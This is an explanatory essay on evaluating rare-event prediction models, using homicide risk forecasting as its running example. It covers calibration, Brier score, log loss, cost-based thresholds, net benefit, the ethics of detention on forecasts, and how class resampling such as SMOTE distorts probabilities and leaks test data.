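Dividing people into ten equal groups is a poor way to check calibration for homicide. In the example, each group has 10,000 people, and the top group contains at least 80 of the 100 killers. Even in that group, no more than 1 percent kill, and the average combines people whose risks may differ a hundredfold. The other nine groups share at most 20 killers, about two each, so chance largely determines where their points fall. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve with confidence intervals, but that also requires enough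 cases. They report that early recommendations called for at least 100 to 200 people with the outcome. At the U.S. murder rate, that means following between 2.4 and 4.9 million people for a year.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024), a guide for medical researchers, recommends also calculating these measures for key subgroups, such as ethnic groups and regions. A homicide model could be calibrated for a city as a whole while overstating the risk in one neighbourhood and understating it in another.

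All these checks also depend on the quality of the records. If prosecutors charge only half of killers, a model trained on charges can look perfectly calibrated while understating the risk of killing by half.

Good calibration is also not enough. A forecast of 0.1 percent for everyone in the example is calibrated, because 0.1 percent of them kill, but it does not distinguish people at higher risk from people at lower risk.

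### Why overall scores look excellent

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between each person's predicted probability and their outcome (1 for a killing, 0 for none). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent for everyone scores 0.25.

Forecasting a risk of 0.1 percent for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.000999. Each of the 100 killers adds almost 1 to the sum of squared errors, and each of the 99,900 others adds a millionth. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that forecasting the base rate π for everyone always scores π − π², which is close to zero when the outcome is rare. Forecasting zero risk for everyone scores 0.001, only one millionth worse.

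Hoessly also shows that a low Brier score is not evidence of good calibration. An error in a forecast probability raises the expected score by the square of the error, so forecasting 1 percent for someone whose true risk is 0.1 percent adds only 0.00008. In one of Hoessly's simulations, with 300 patients, correct probabilities usually scored between 0.037 and 0.074. Adding ten percentage points to every probability moved the range only to between 0.050 and 0.080, so a score of 0.06 could have come from either set of forecasts.

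Expected calibration error, or ECE, is worse for this purpose. The usual version divides the scale from 0 to 100 percent into ten bins of equal width and averages the gaps between the mean prediction and the observed rate in each bin, weighted by the number of people in the bin. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which examines how resampling damages calibration, uses these ten bins alongside the Brier score. In the example, almost everyone's risk is below 10 percent. If all the predictions fall in the first bin, ECE measures only calibration in the large, so randomly shuffling a calibrated model's probabilities among the 100,000 people would leave ECE at zero.

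Large errors about a few people hardly affect expected calibration error (ECE), a weakness that *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also points out. In a sample of more than 90,000 people, giving 100 harmless people a 90 percent risk of killing would add less than 0.001 to ECE. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), ECE also tends to fall as the sample grows, even when the model's calibration is no better.

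One remedy is to compare a model with a forecast that gives everyone the base rate. The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that forecast's, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. Another remedy is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Researchers can scale it in the same way. In the table, the example model gives each flagged person a risk of 1.6 percent and everyone else 0.02 percent, the rates at which people in the two groups kill. The last row shows the much stronger model that puts all 100 killers in a group of 1,000.

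| Forecast | Brier score | Scaled Brier | Log loss | Scaled log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0.001000 | −0.001 | infinite | – |
| 0.1% for everyone | 0.000999 | 0 | 0.0079 | 0 |
| Example model | 0.000987 | 0.012 | 0.0060 | 0.24 |
| 10% for 1,000 people, 0% for the rest | 0.000900 | 0.10 | 0.0033 | 0.59 |

Scaling removes the false impression of excellence, but scaled scores are hard to interpret. The example model finds 80 percent of the killers and gets a scaled Brier score of about 1 percent, and even the strongest model in the table gets only 10 percent. A score near zero may mean that the model is poor or that no model could do much better. As Hoessly points out, even the true probabilities have an unscaled Brier score close to π − π² if everyone's risk is similar.

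Log loss separates the forecasts more clearly because it depends on ratios between probabilities. For a person who kills, a forecast of 1.6 percent instead of 0.02 percent halves the log loss but lowers the squared error by only 3 percent. But log loss also counts differences that have no practical importance. Giving a killer a risk of 0.001 percent raises the log loss much more than giving 0.01 percent, although no agency would act on either figure. If the model gives even one killer a risk of zero, the whole score becomes infinite. Both scores are useful for comparing models on the same data, but neither measures whether acting on a model would help.

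### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Whether to act depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose a person's probability of killing is p. Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the flag is a mistake if they do not kill. Leaving them alone has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, and rearranging this gives

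flag if p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, F is 1 and M is 10, so the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. A ratio of 19 to 1 gives 5 percent, and 99 to 1 gives 1 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which maximises accuracy. Philadelphia's probation department chose a ratio of 2.6 to 1 for a later model of serious crime, which would give a threshold of 28 percent by this formula.

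The formula does not include the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues stress that class imbalance describes a population, while the cost of errors depends on the decision. A rare outcome does not by itself justify a low threshold. An analyst who sets the cost ratio at 999 to 1 because there are 999 non-killers for every killer has made an ethical judgement without giving an ethical reason for it.

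The formula assumes that the probabilities are right. If a model overstates everyone's odds tenfold, an agency using the 9.1 percent threshold will flag people whose true risk is just 1 percent, as if 100 false alarms were as bad as one miss. An agency can avoid this by trying every threshold on past data and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm. When Van Calster and colleagues did so for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, counting a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold was 6 percent instead of the 10 percent that the formula gives. ADNEX underestimated risk in those data, where 23 percent more women had malignant tumours than it predicted.

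The formula also treats each decision separately, but when a programme has a fixed number of places, flagging one person means leaving out another. For that case, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend measures such as precision at k, provided that more than k people would benefit from a place. An agency with 1,000 places needs a cost threshold to tell whether it should fill them all.

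### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin turned this reasoning into a performance measure in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their starting point was that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment shows how that patient weighs the two kinds of error. For a threshold t and a population of n people,

net benefit = hits / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

When the threshold t is based on the harm of each type of error, t / (1 − t) equals F / M, the harm of one false alarm divided by the harm of one miss. Net benefit uses this ratio to convert false alarms into an equivalent number of misses, subtracts that number from the hits, and divides the result by the population size. Flagging nobody always gives a net benefit of zero because it produces no hits or false alarms.

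In the example, the model flags 80 killers and 4,995 other people. At a 1 percent threshold, 99 false alarms offset one hit, so the 4,995 false alarms offset about 50 hits. That leaves about 30 net hits among 100,000 people, a net benefit of 0.0003. At a 5 percent threshold, 19 false alarms offset one hit, so the false alarms offset about 263 hits and the net is −183. Using the list is therefore better than flagging no one at the 1 percent threshold, but worse at the 5 percent threshold.

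The table also gives net hits for other lists, including two from Saito and Rehmsmeier's early model, which concentrates killers at the very top of its ranking.

| People flagged | Killers | False alarms | 99 to 1 (1%) | 19 to 1 (5%) | 10 to 1 (9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 100, early model | 17 | 83 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Top 1,000, early model | 31 | 969 | 21 | −20 | −66 |
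| 5,075, example model | 80 | 4,995 | 30 | −183 | −420 |
| Everyone | 100 | 99,900 | −909 | −5,158 | −9,890 |

A list has a positive net benefit exactly when its precision is above the threshold. The example model's precision is 1.6 percent, so its list is worth using only if a miss is more than 62 times as bad as a false alarm. A model whose list has a negative net benefit may still be useful, because a shorter list from the same ranking might have a positive one. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated and the list is cut off at the threshold, net benefit cannot fall below zero, because everyone on the list is worth flagging.

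A decision curve plots net benefit against a range of thresholds, usually with lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every medical study report one, along with a calibration plot. The maximum net benefit is the base rate, 0.001 in the example, so the values are tiny for rare outcomes. Some researchers divide net benefit by the base rate, which gives the example model a value of 0.30 at the 1 percent threshold.

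Net benefit and the Brier score can disagree about which model is better. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared two tests for a condition that 20 percent of patients have. One had a recall of 95 percent and a specificity of 50 percent, and the other had these figures reversed. If the condition is fatal when missed but easy to treat when found, the first test is clearly preferable. At a 5 percent threshold, its net benefit was 0.169, against 0.098 for the second. But the second had the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, because most patients did not have the condition. Assel and Vickers (2025) found the same problem with F1, which favored a test with greater specificity in a cancer example where missing a case could be fatal.

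Flores and colleagues reply that the Brier score is meaningful in itself, because it averages the loss from a model's decisions over every threshold from 0 to 100 percent, with equal weight. The problem is that this range includes thresholds nobody would choose. This explains the example model's scaled Brier score of 1 percent. The model's highest probability is 1.6 percent, so at every threshold above that, over 98 percent of the range, it flags nobody, just as a forecast of the base rate would.

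Their solution is to average only over a plausible range of thresholds. They tested it on models of breast cancer risk, where experts disagree about whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66, 2 or 3 percent. A model tuned to a 2 percent threshold had a worse log loss than the standard version over all thresholds (0.193 against 0.155) but a better one between 1.66 and 3 percent (0.0123 against 0.0153). The method also suits homicide prediction, where people who disagree about the exact cost ratio may still agree on a range. If they agree on a range of 10 to 1 to 99 to 1, the early model's top 100 is worth flagging at every ratio in it, while the example model's list is worth flagging only near 99 to 1.

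Few researchers evaluate models this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15 percent across the survey used the Brier score. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that, at any single threshold, the same model always scores best on net benefit and the corresponding Brier loss, so the disagreement is about how to combine results across thresholds.

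### What a false alarm costs

This arithmetic does not determine the cost ratio, which depends on what happens to the people on the list. In medicine, Millard and colleagues say, a low threshold is reasonable for statins, because unnecessary treatment does little harm, and a higher one is reasonable for major cancer surgery. An agency could use the same homicide forecast to offer someone a job and counselling, to watch them more closely or to lock them up, and each use needs its own threshold.

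Giving false alarms very little weight is easiest to justify when a flag brings an offer of help that the person can refuse. Suppose an unneeded offer is one thousandth as bad as a killing. The example model's 4,995 false alarms then cancel only about 5 of its 80 hits. But help costs money that could be spent on someone else, and being on a list of likely killers may harm a person if an employer or a police officer learns of it. If police later use the same list to choose people to stop and search, each false alarm does more harm, and the threshold that suited the offer of help is far too low.

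Detention is the hardest case. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) considered the confinement of people because of mental illness. They imagined a test much like the example model, applied to 100,000 people of whom 100 will kill. It identifies 95 of the killers and wrongly identifies 4,995 others. They asked how anyone who accepts the maxim that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer could justify confining more than 50 harmless people to stop one dangerous one.

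Both sides of that comparison are ratios of the harm done by one kind of error to the harm done by the other. Under the maxim, a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which implies a threshold of 91 percent. Confining everyone the test identifies makes sense only if missing a killer is at least 53 times as bad as confining a harmless person, which implies a threshold below 1.9 percent. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because acquitting a guilty person does not always lead to another crime, whereas every miss in the example is a death.

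Their second argument does not depend on the arithmetic. They said that background data could already identify groups in which 50 to 80 percent would soon commit crimes, and that society left people in those groups free until they committed one. They therefore considered it unjustified to confine mentally ill people on much weaker forecasts, though they accepted that dangerousness was a proper concern of the law. If killing were five times as common among people with paranoia as among others, confining everyone with paranoia would mean holding 199 people who would not kill for each one who would.

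Livermore and colleagues considered two answers to this. The first is that waiting for a crime respects people's responsibility for their choices, a reason that doesn't apply to people who would not be held responsible. They replied that most mentally ill people would be legally responsible for a crime, so the argument could cover only a few. The second is that mentally ill people can benefit from treatment. Livermore and colleagues saw no reason to think that dangerous people without a mental illness would benefit less.

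Psychiatrists who opposed strict commitment laws worried most about misses. According to Hoffman's *Living With Your Rights Off*, some protested that the law allowed patients to "die with their rights on". Their objection points to a real gap in the argument from numbers, since whether 50 harmless people committed for each killer is too many depends on the value of the life saved. But Hoffman notes that they relied on anecdotes and assumed that prompt hospital treatment would have prevented the deaths.

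Pretrial detention raises the same dispute. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) defines the number needed to detain as 1 divided by precision, which is the number of people held for each violent offence prevented if detention always works. Current "high risk for violence" labels have a precision of 8 to 17 percent, so the number is between about 6 and 12, compared with 63 for the example model. The paper also cites a cost-benefit analysis in which Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention requires a risk well above 50 percent, which implies that wrongful detention is worse than a missed offence. Homicide is worse than most violent offences, which would justify a lower threshold, but hardly anyone has a risk of killing even close to 50 percent.

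Some people would reject the whole calculation. Livermore and colleagues thought that imprisonment is morally tolerable because the prisoner is guilty, and doubted that anyone would accept a system that jailed people merely because doing so served a social purpose. On this view, confining a harmless person is a wrong that no number of true positives can offset. An agency that detains people on forecasts has accepted some cost ratio, whether or not it writes one down. This is the usual reply to the objection, but it does not refute it, because a society can rule out detention on forecasts and still weigh harms when it chooses among the remaining options.

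### Who sets the ratio, and whether the flag helps

In Philadelphia the researchers left the choice of cost ratio to the probation department. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the tool's two developers, told Nancy Ritter of the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, that balancing the errors "is not the job of the team's statisticians", because an agency's leaders have to live with the consequences.

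Officials who choose the threshold bear only some of the consequences of its errors. Most of the harm from false alarms falls on people on probation, and most of the harm from misses falls on the victims of missed offenders. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) makes a similar point about judges who choose between release, supervision and detention, since arrestees bear at least part of the burden of the last two. Officials are also blamed more for misses than for false alarms, because a killing by someone they released becomes news, while nobody can identify the harmless people they held unnecessarily. Livermore and colleagues described psychiatrists and courts that kept patients confined to protect themselves from censure. Publishing the ratio used to weigh false alarms against misses would at least let the people who bear the consequences challenge it.

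The ratio also governs the trade-off between false positives and false negatives only within a single model. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives, because a different model may make fewer of both. The search for such a model should come before any argument about how many false positives to accept to save one life.

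The last assumption is that flagging someone does some good. The M in the threshold formula is the harm that flagging would have prevented, which equals the harm of a killing only if the intervention always works. Suppose a killing is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but the programme prevents only one in ten of the killings its participants would otherwise commit. The ratio of M to the harm of a false alarm is then 9.9 to 1, and the threshold rises from 1 to 9.2 percent. The example model's 80 hits would lead to only 8 prevented killings, while its false alarms would do as much harm as 50 killings. To offset that harm, the programme would have to prevent 63 percent of the killings its participants would otherwise commit.

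No performance metric measures that percentage, because it depends on the programme and on the people who run it. Livermore and colleagues observed that a patient's need for treatment does not mean that an effective treatment exists or that anyone will provide it. The benefit also depends on how staff respond to the flags. In simulations of judges in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), moving the threshold changed how much a risk tool improved their decisions. If an intervention prevents no killings, M is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, so the agency should flag nobody, however well the model ranks people.

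## Experiments on resampling and weighting

An agency that considers one missed killing as bad as 99 false alarms can train a model on the original data and flag everyone whose predicted risk is above 1 percent. Many researchers instead change the training data, or the penalties for errors, until killers as a group have as much weight as everyone else combined, and then flag people who score above 50 percent. They usually do this because a model trained on the original data flags almost nobody at a 50 percent threshold, as happened with Berk and colleagues' logistic regression in Philadelphia.

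Resampling changes the mix of positives and negatives in the training data, while weighting changes how much each error counts. The best-known resampling method, SMOTE, dates from 2002. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works had cited it by November 2026, including more than 5,000 published in 2025.

### How the methods work

Suppose the training data are the 100,000 people from the earlier example, 100 of whom kill. Random undersampling keeps all 100 killers and a random 100 of the other 99,900 people. The classes are then equal in size, but the model learns nothing from 99.9 percent of the non-killers. Random oversampling keeps everyone and duplicates randomly chosen killers until they fill 99,900 records, so each killer appears about 999 times. This loses no data, but a flexible model may memorise the details of 100 people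 instead of learning what they have in common.

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique, adds invented killers instead of copies. For each real killer, it finds the five other killers with the most similar characteristics and picks one of them at random. It then places a new case at a random point on the straight line between the two:

new case = x + λ(x′ − x)

Here x and x′ are the characteristics of the two killers, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one killer is 20 years old with two violent arrests, the other is 24 with six, and λ is 0.25, the new case is 21 years old with three violent arrests. Balancing the example data takes 99,800 such cases, 998 for each real killer.

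Interpolating between cases makes little sense for characteristics such as sex or type of offence, which have no values between categories, so researchers have to round the result or use a variant of the method. SMOTE also adds less variety than one might expect. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that, with the default settings, the invented cases get closer to being copies of the real ones as the data set grows.

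Class weights change the penalty for errors without changing the data. In the example, an error about a killer would count 999 times as much as an error about anyone else. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model with a weight of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else, so that the two groups had equal importance.

Researchers can also balance the classes within a random forest, which grows hundreds of classification trees, each on a different random sample of the training cases, and combines their results. With stratified sampling, they choose how many positives and negatives each tree receives. The same review describes a model of suicide attempts in which every tree received equal numbers of both. If each of 500 trees in the homicide example received 100 non-killers, the forest would use about 39 percent of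 the non-killers, compared with 0.1 percent under simple undersampling. Berk and colleagues used stratified sampling in their Philadelphia forest.

### What balancing does to the probabilities

Suppose a researcher keeps every killer but only a fraction b of the non-killers. Among people whose true risk is p, the killers all remain, while the share who do not kill shrinks from 1 − p to b(1 − p). The risk that the model learns for these people is therefore

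p / (p + b(1 − p))

Undersampling divides everyone's odds by b. Copying each killer's record 1/b times, or giving killers a weight of 1/b, has the same effect. The table shows what a true risk becomes when a researcher balances the classes equally.

| True risk | Learned risk, base rate 1% (b = 1/99) | Learned risk, base rate 0.1% (b = 1/999) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
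| 6% | 86% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 96% | 99.6% |

A judge who read the 86 percent as a probability would think a defendant was very likely to kill, but 94 of every 100 such defendants would not.

After the classes are balanced, a person with a higher true risk still has a higher learned risk, so a model that learns these risks exactly ranks people in the same order and has the same ROC AUC and average precision as before. But a score of 50 percent in balanced data corresponds to a true risk equal to the base rate. A researcher who balances the classes and flags everyone above 50 percent is therefore using the base rate as the threshold, which is also the threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy.

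Anyone who knows b can undo the distortion. If q is the learned risk, the true risk is

p = bq / (bq + 1 − q)

Applied to the 86 percent in the table, this gives back 6 percent.

In logistic regression the correction is a single subtraction, which King and Zeng (2001) recommended to political scientists in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. They wanted to reduce the cost of collecting data. Of their 303,814 observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, only 1,042, or 0.34 percent, were at war. Most of the rest were pairs with hardly any relationship, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia. King and Zeng advised researchers to collect all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which could save about 99 percent of the variable costs.

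Little is lost because each case adds information in proportion to p(1 − p). Someone with a 10 percent risk adds about 90 times as much as someone with a 0.1 percent risk, and the cases in which the event happens tend to have the higher risks. After fitting the model to the reduced sample, in which a share s of cases are positive, the researcher adjusts the intercept:

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[ (1 − π)/π × s/(1 − s) ]

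With a base rate of 1 percent and a balanced sample, the correction subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from the logistic regression's intercept. The other coefficients do not change. Alternatively, King and Zeng weight the sampled cases so that each class's weighted share matches its share of the population.

Both corrections require random sampling within each class. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients from one hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. The patients also differ from the sample because they sought care and received the right tests, so the model would partly predict who goes to hospital, and adjusting the intercept cannot correct this.

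### Why weights and thresholds are nearly interchangeable

The distortion can also be deliberate. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived how many negatives to keep so that an ordinary learning method makes the best decisions for given costs. If the right threshold is t and the method uses a threshold of 50 percent, the researcher multiplies the number of negatives by t / (1 − t), which equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, an agency could therefore keep one negative in ten, give positives a weight of 10, or leave the data alone and flag everyone with a predicted risk above 9.1 percent. All three approaches flag the same people if the model's probabilities are right.

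*On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* shows that, under mild conditions, a well-chosen threshold on estimated probabilities and a training method that gives the two classes equal weight both approach the best possible balanced accuracy as the data grow.

Real data sets are finite, and *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* cautions that nobody knows the true probabilities on which the theory relies. A model that is too simple for the data fits best where the weight is greatest, so weighting can change how it ranks cases as well as its threshold. By contrast, weighting may have little effect on a flexible model. If a tree keeps splitting until every final group contains only killers or only non-killers, extra weight on the killers cannot change any group's label. Elkan argued that changing the class balance has little effect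 on standard decision trees, and recommended learning from the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

SMOTE fits the theory least well. The cases it invents have a different distribution from the real killers, so no single value of b describes the change. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, the analytic correction repaired the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE.

### Does balancing improve the ranking?

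Balancing moves the threshold and distorts the probabilities, so the case for it depends on whether it also helps a model rank people better. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested this for logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, which simulated 24 situations. The base rate was 1, 10 or 30 percent, the number of predictors ranged from 3 to 24, and the training set had 2,500 or 5,000 cases. In each situation they generated 2,000 training sets and fitted models to the original data and to versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. They then tested every model on 100,000 new cases with the original base rate.

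The models trained on the original data did not have a lower median ROC AUC than the models trained on balanced data in any situation. Undersampling often made the ranking worse, especially when the base rate was low and the training set was small. In one situation it left about 25 positives and 25 negatives to fit a model with 24 predictors, and standard logistic regression failed to converge.

Balancing the training data distorted the probabilities almost exactly as the formula predicts. van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the calibration intercept, which is below zero when the predicted log odds are too high on average and above zero when they are too low. With balanced training data, its median was −4.5 or lower at a base rate of 1 percent (theoretical value −4.6), −2.1 or lower at 10 percent (−2.2) and −0.7 or lower at 30 percent (−0.8). Re-estimating the intercept on the original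 data brought the medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03. SMOTE had also made the predictions too extreme, which this step could not correct because it does not change the calibration slope.

They then fitted models to data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20 percent of them malignant. At a threshold of 50 percent, the model trained on the original data had a recall of 31 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. Balancing the data, or lowering the threshold to 19 percent, gave a recall between 69 and 75 percent and a specificity between 74 and 78 percent. ROC AUC was about 0.80 for all the models. But the models trained on balanced data overstated the risk so much that, at thresholds of 30 percent or more, using them was worse than referring no one for specialist surgery.

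Logistic regression is a fairly rigid model, and most recent forecasting tools use more flexible ones. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to six algorithms, including random forests, support vector machines (which look for the boundary that best separates two classes) and XGBoost (which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it). They simulated 2,000 data sets for each of 18 scenarios, with base rates of 50, 20 or 2 percent. Balancing made the models overstate risk in nearly every case. At a base rate of 2 percent, the undersampled models had Brier scores between 0.17 and 0.22, about ten times as bad as predicting zero risk for everyone.

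At a base rate of 2 percent, every form of balancing improved ranking, measured by ROC AUC, for support vector machines and random forests but worsened it for XGBoost. The gains were small, and adjusting the intercept often failed to restore calibration. After that adjustment, a few combinations, such as undersampling with a random forest, did slightly better than training on the original data in some situations.

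Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, found a similar division in real data. They collected 73 imbalanced data sets and trained seven kinds of classifier on each, with and without five oversampling methods. They repeated every run seven times with different random splits and chose the settings on validation data kept separate from the test data. The table gives the averages for four of the classifiers.

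| Classifier | ROC AUC, original data | ROC AUC, SMOTE | F1, original data, 50% threshold | F1, SMOTE, 50% threshold | F1, original data, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.673 | 0.804 | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Decision tree | 0.790 | 0.808 | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| XGBoost | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

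SMOTE greatly improved the neural network but did not improve how well CatBoost ranked cases. CatBoost, another method that builds trees in sequence, was the best of the seven methods, and without SMOTE it still performed much better than the neural network did with it. SMOTE gained its reputation from comparisons at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 50 percent, it raised CatBoost's F1 from 0.444 to 0.529, but moving the threshold of the original model raised F1 to 0.532. Moving the threshold also takes less computation, because it requires training the model only once.

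*Evaluating resampling methods on a real-life highly imbalanced online credit card payments* (2022) reports an extreme version of the same pattern. Undersampling raised CatBoost's recall by 757 percent and its F1 by 57 percent, but lowered its precision by 84 percent and its AUPRC by 18 percent. The fall in AUPRC indicates that the model ranked payments less accurately and gained recall by flagging many more of them, so a researcher who looked only at recall or F1 would wrongly conclude that undersampling had helped. All seven resampling methods tested lowered CatBoost's AUPRC.

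Medical researchers have since repeated the test on their own or colleagues' published models. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with base rates from about 2 to 35 percent. In several cases they asked the original researchers to retrain their models, changing only the class balance. The typical change in ROC AUC was −0.002 with random oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. Brier scores typically rose by between 0.029 and 0.080.

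One of their models used XGBoost to predict undiagnosed diabetes, which 4 percent of the people in the data had. Undersampling left the ROC AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. The undersampled model ranked people as well as the original did, but it estimated their risk far less accurately than predicting 4 percent for everyone, which would have given a Brier score of 0.038.

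Class weights appear to harm calibration less than resampling does in models made of many trees, though the evidence is thin. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* compared the methods on five data sets with random forests and gradient boosting. Expected calibration error was 0.052 without any balancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. Recalibrating the SMOTE models on held-out data cut their error to 0.021, but their average ROC AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.848, so they no longer ranked cases better than the models without SMOTE (0.850).

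The largest error in that comparison, 0.395, came from undersampling a data set with 34 positives. The paper attributes it to the small training sets, of about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But balancing the control sample also distorted its base rate, so the control cannot show how much of the error came from the small sample and how much from the distorted base rate.

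### Cases where balancing helped

The clearest success comes from forecasting crime. Kadar, Maculan and Feuerriegel (2019), in *Public decision support for low population density areas*, forecast burglaries in Aargau, a mostly rural Swiss canton. They divided its built-up land into 10,149 cells of 200 by 200 metres and predicted which cells would have a burglary on each day over three years. Only 6,266 of the 11,123,304 cell-days had one, or 0.06 percent, close to the 0.05 percent in the earlier example of a homicide map. They trained their models on the first two years and tested them on the third, which kept its original base rate.

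Their method repeats undersampling many times:

1. Keep every cell-day with a burglary and draw an equal number of the others at random.
2. Train a random forest on this balanced sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are ten forests, each with a different sample of cell-days without a burglary.
4. Average the ten predictions for each new cell-day.

The hit rate in the table is the share of burglary cells that fall within the riskiest 5 percent of cells each day. Choosing cells at random would give 5 percent.

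| Training method (random forest) | Hit rate at 5% of cells | Area under the hit-rate curve |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 18.1% | 0.754 |
| Higher cost for missed burglaries | 21.0% | 0.769 |
| Random oversampling | 15.5% | 0.593 |
| SMOTE | 16.2% | 0.590 |
| One undersampled forest | 23.3% | 0.773 |
| Ten undersampled forests, averaged | 24.6% | 0.779 |

The improvement came from better ranking rather than a different threshold, because every method flagged the same number of cells. Most of the gain came from undersampling once, and averaging ten forests added only 1.3 points. When Kadar and colleagues replaced the forests with a form of logistic regression, a single undersampled model had a hit rate of 24.6 percent, and ten of them had 24.7 percent. The gain over the original data may therefore be due more to the weakness of an unadjusted forest than to a general benefit of balancing.

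That weakness probably arises because, when positives are very rare, most trees put most cases into groups with no positives, so thousands of cases score at or near zero and the forest can barely rank them. Undersampling makes the numbers of positives and negatives equal and spreads the scores out. Oversampling helps little because the copies of a burglary all end up in the same small group. This would also explain why Carriero and colleagues' simulated forests often stayed well calibrated after oversampling.

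Other exceptions also involve forests. In Andersen and colleagues' study, the only model whose ROC AUC rose after undersampling was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, from 3.7 million measurements with a base rate of about 2 percent. Its ROC AUC increased from 0.88 to 0.91, but its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the ranking improved overall but worsened near the top. For a short list, the loss near the top matters more than the overall gain. The Aargau forecasts also improved at the top, which makes them stronger evidence for an agency with limited resources.

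*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of data. On most data sets, tuned random forests, logistic regression and a boosting method trained without balancing were competitive with those trained on balanced data, judged by AUPRC, but balancing improved the results on extremely imbalanced data sets. Homicide is rarer than any outcome simulated by van den Goorbergh or Carriero and their colleagues, whose lowest rates were 1 and 2 percent, so their results do not rule out a benefit from undersampling when training a forest on a whole city's records.

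The number of positives matters as well as their share. King and Zeng warned that logistic regression can underestimate the probability of rare events even in samples of thousands. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, points out that the problem comes from the small number of events, not their low percentage. In Allison's view, 20 events among 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 among 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty, although the base rate is 2 percent each time. Kadar and colleagues had more than 4,000 burglaries in two years of training data. A city with 50 killings a year would have 100 over the same period, and no balancing method would add information about killings beyond those 100.

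### Leaks into the test data

Some of the reported benefits of resampling come from faulty tests. The most common fault is resampling the whole data set before dividing it into training and test data. With random oversampling, each of the 100 killers in the example has about 999 copies. An 80/20 split then puts about 800 copies of each killer in the training set and about 200 in the test set. A model could find every killer in the test set by memorising those 100 people, without learning anything about anyone else.

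Applying SMOTE before splitting the data also leaks information, but less visibly. An invented killer in the test set lies on a line between two real killers who are probably in the training set, along with hundreds of other invented cases on the same line. A model can recognise such a case much more easily than a new person. Intharah and colleagues examined 300 randomly chosen applications of SMOTE and estimated that 37 percent resampled the data before splitting them. In *Predicting stroke occurrence*, a personal project on health records, measured performance fell once the analyst applied oversampling correctly.

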